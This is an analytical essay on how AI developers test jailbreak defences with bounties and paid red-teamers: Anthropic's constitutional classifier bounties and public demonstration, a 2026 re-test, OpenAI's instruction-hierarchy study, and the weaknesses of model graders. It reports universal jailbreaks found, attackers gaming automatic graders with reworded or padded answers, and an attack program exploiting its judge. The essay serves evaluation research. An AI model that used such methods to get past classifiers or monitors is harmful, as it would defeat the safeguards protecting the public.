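One report did appear to succeed on everything. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the output, and did not count it. Excluding it is reasonable for a claim about the classifiers, but it was a break of the whole system, since an attacker benefits whichever component fails.

The tested version was also too strict to use as a product, since it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The developers then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. They tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts, of which 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% against the same model without classifiers. This is a large improvement, measured on a fixed set of attacks. Bounty participants had attacked the stricter version, so their failure is not evidence that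 the practical version is robust.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The programme paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, far below the rate Schneier assumed for a competent cryptanalyst. The headline prize was larger than many in this field, but an attacker who expected to fail had little financial reason to continue.

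### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, it added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get answers to all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations, which Anthropic estimates took 3,700 hours.

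Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team, did so in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, because its user had supplied parts of an answer and adapted the method for some questions. The other two did not meet the contest's definition of universal. The company paid the four participants a total of $55,000 and published its verdict three days after the demonstration closed, whereas the advisory board of 2020 left no public verdict.

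Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier for attackers than a real attack would be. An automatic grader immediately told them whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying to follow the answer. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live product it could have watched for suspicious users and patched weaknesses.

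There is too little data to conclude that the private bounty's system was stronger, even though attackers spent more hours on it and none broke it. If attackers find a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, they will find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The questions and participants also differed.

### The re-test of 2026

Anthropic continued its bounties on later versions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report four of these bounties in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. This partly meets Willison's objection, because the results now include attacks that are not universal.

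| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, with a stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

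The first row shows a rebuilt version of the 2025 design. People reported taking an average of 27 hours to find universal jailbreaks in it. The production system first checks the guarded model's internal activity and runs a separate classifier only when that activity looks suspicious. It needs 3.5% of the extra computation that the older design did. Participants spent about 1,736 hours testing it.

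The third row is the most useful for judging what a bounty proves. Participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that worked on all eight questions. A footnote adds that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. This admission is easier to believe than a report that the system survived would be, because the developer had no reason to invent it.

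Cunningham and colleagues describe the production system as the most robust of the four. It had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the oldest design. But that rate is based on one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, far fewer attempts than in the bounty in which participants broke the oldest design four times. At the oldest design's rates, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but they would produce one or none about 12% of the time and no universal jailbreak about 32% of the time.

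These calculations assume that attempts were independent and equally skilled, but they were not. For the last two systems, the organisers raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes. Both changes should have made attackers more effective, so the low count is somewhat more impressive than the calculations suggest.

### OpenAI's paid test of a training method

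Other developers pay people to attack a model over a set of tasks, then report how often the attacks succeed. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *IH-Challenge* to test a method of training models to respect an order of authority. When instructions conflict, a model should put the system prompt first, then the application developer's instructions, then the user's, then any text returned by a tool. The researchers trained GPT-5 Mini on such conflicts while another model kept generating new attacks.

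They then hired 127 people across the United States and asked each to attack ten combinations of a system and a task type, such as keeping a PIN secret. Participants could refine an attack after each failure.

| System | Tasks attempted | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| After training | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| After training, with a monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

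The monitor is a second copy of the trained model that checks each reply for violations. A "task" appears to mean one person's work on one combination. The table covers 804 tasks, but 127 people with ten tasks each would make 1,270, so some may be missing.

The payment rule gave workers a reason to attempt hard targets and keep their methods secret. The organisers added $30 to a combination's bounty for each worker assigned to it, and the workers who broke that combination split the bounty. With the usual 17 workers, the bounty was $510. A sole winner took all of it, while 17 winners would have received $30 each.

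The gain from training is far too large to be chance. The monitor's gain is less certain. It amounts to 31 broken tasks against 19, and a difference that size could arise by chance about 7% of the time even if the tasks were independent.

OpenAI chose the tasks, the attackers and the length of the test. These choices matter more for the figures themselves than for the comparison between the three systems, which all faced the same kinds of worker, task and reward. The model had also trained on these types of task. It improved on other benchmarks too, but the human test did not measure how it would perform against people with their own goals.

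The 11.7% success rate is per person, so a group is more likely to succeed. If 17 people each independently had that chance, at least one would succeed 88% of the time, or 71% of the time with the monitor. The true shares would be lower because some tasks were probably much harder than others. Still, the difference between individual and group rates explains how Guo and colleagues can report a low rate per person when Nasr's competitors, counted together, broke every defence. When Guo and colleagues trained an automated attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate kept rising as training went on.

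### When the judge is a model

Results on the OpenAI tasks are easier to verify because a short Python program checks whether a reply broke the rule. The researchers released this grading code with the tasks, so anyone can run it. They left out jailbreaks because no such program can decide whether an answer is harmful. Anthropic's questions need a grader that understands the answers, and with hundreds of thousands of attempts, that grader has to be a model.

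For the private bounty, Sharma and colleagues had a model without safeguards answer each question, and used its answers to list the expected facts. Another model gave each submitted answer a point for every expected fact it contained. If the unguarded answers averaged eight points, a submitted answer scoring four would pass.

Participants learned to score points without getting much harmful information. Some reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that scored points through length alone. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the marking, not the classifiers, was the weakest part of their system. The marking scheme also did not reliably separate textbook knowledge from practical help, so it could score an answer too high or too low.

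An attacking program can exploit a judge in the same way. In the tests on StruQ, Nasr and colleagues saw that their reinforcement-learning attacker had found text that scored highly but revealed nothing about the defence. They note that a model acting as judge is vulnerable to adversarial examples, like any other classifier. An attack that searches for a high score may therefore find flaws in the judge before it finds any in the defence.

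The grader in Anthropic's public demonstration was a Claude model, and it refused to mark about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for question 4. Anthropic calculated that better marking would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. It re-marked the work of two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth, because a single error could have decided whether they won a prize.

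Human reviewers can weed out an automatic judge's false positives much faster than they can find the successful attacks it missed. Suppose attackers make 100,000 attempts, of which 100 succeed. The judge correctly accepts 80 of these and wrongly accepts 0.5% of the failed attempts, or about 500. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each accepted attempt needs about 48 hours to remove the false positives. Finding the 20 missed successes would mean reviewing about 99,400 rejected attempts, which would take more than 8,000 hours at the same pace.

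Organisers tend to check reported successes but not most failures. Appeals help catch attempts wrongly marked as failures, because attackers know which of their rejected attempts deserve a second look. Nasr and colleagues had human judges rule on appeals in their competition after finding that AgentDojo's automatic check was sometimes wrong. An appeal is easy to judge when it concerns whether an agent sent an email, but judging whether an answer would help someone make a weapon requires an expert, and few people are qualified.

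Reviewers also have to judge how useful a successful attack is, because an attack that gets past the classifiers can leave the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks on Claude Opus 4, whose score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one and 49% under the other. They were not much reassured, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find a method that reduces capability less.

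### What developers withhold, and why critics object

Sharma and colleagues left some details of their method out of the paper to keep the system secure. Publishing the successful answers would also spread the information that the classifiers are meant to block. These are sound reasons to withhold material, but readers then have to rely on the developer's judgement. For example, outsiders cannot confirm that the high-scoring answers in the private bounty were as unhelpful as the researchers believed.

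Nasr and colleagues want much more openness, although several of them work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They ask companies to tell human attackers about every defence in a system, and academic researchers to release their code with an easy way to try attacks by hand. They admit that their own attack programs could be misused, but think keeping such tools private would be more dangerous, because developers would go on deploying defences that only look robust.

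The two sides disagree less about disclosing harmful answers than about disclosing the defence itself. A developer can keep the answers secret and still let outsiders query the system, as Anthropic did in its demonstration and as Google does by selling Model Armor. Queries were enough for people to find a universal jailbreak in a week. But some attacks need a model's parameters, and in Mądry's CIFAR-10 challenge, tests without access to them had greatly overstated robust accuracy. If a company released a classifier's parameters, however, any attacker could practise on a private copy without limits or monitoring.

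Selective disclosure also makes a defence harder to assess. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and American government AI institutes and the research group FAR.AI for testing versions of their system, but the footnote about universal jailbreaks omits which experts found them, how many hours they needed, and whether anyone tried the same attacks on the production system.
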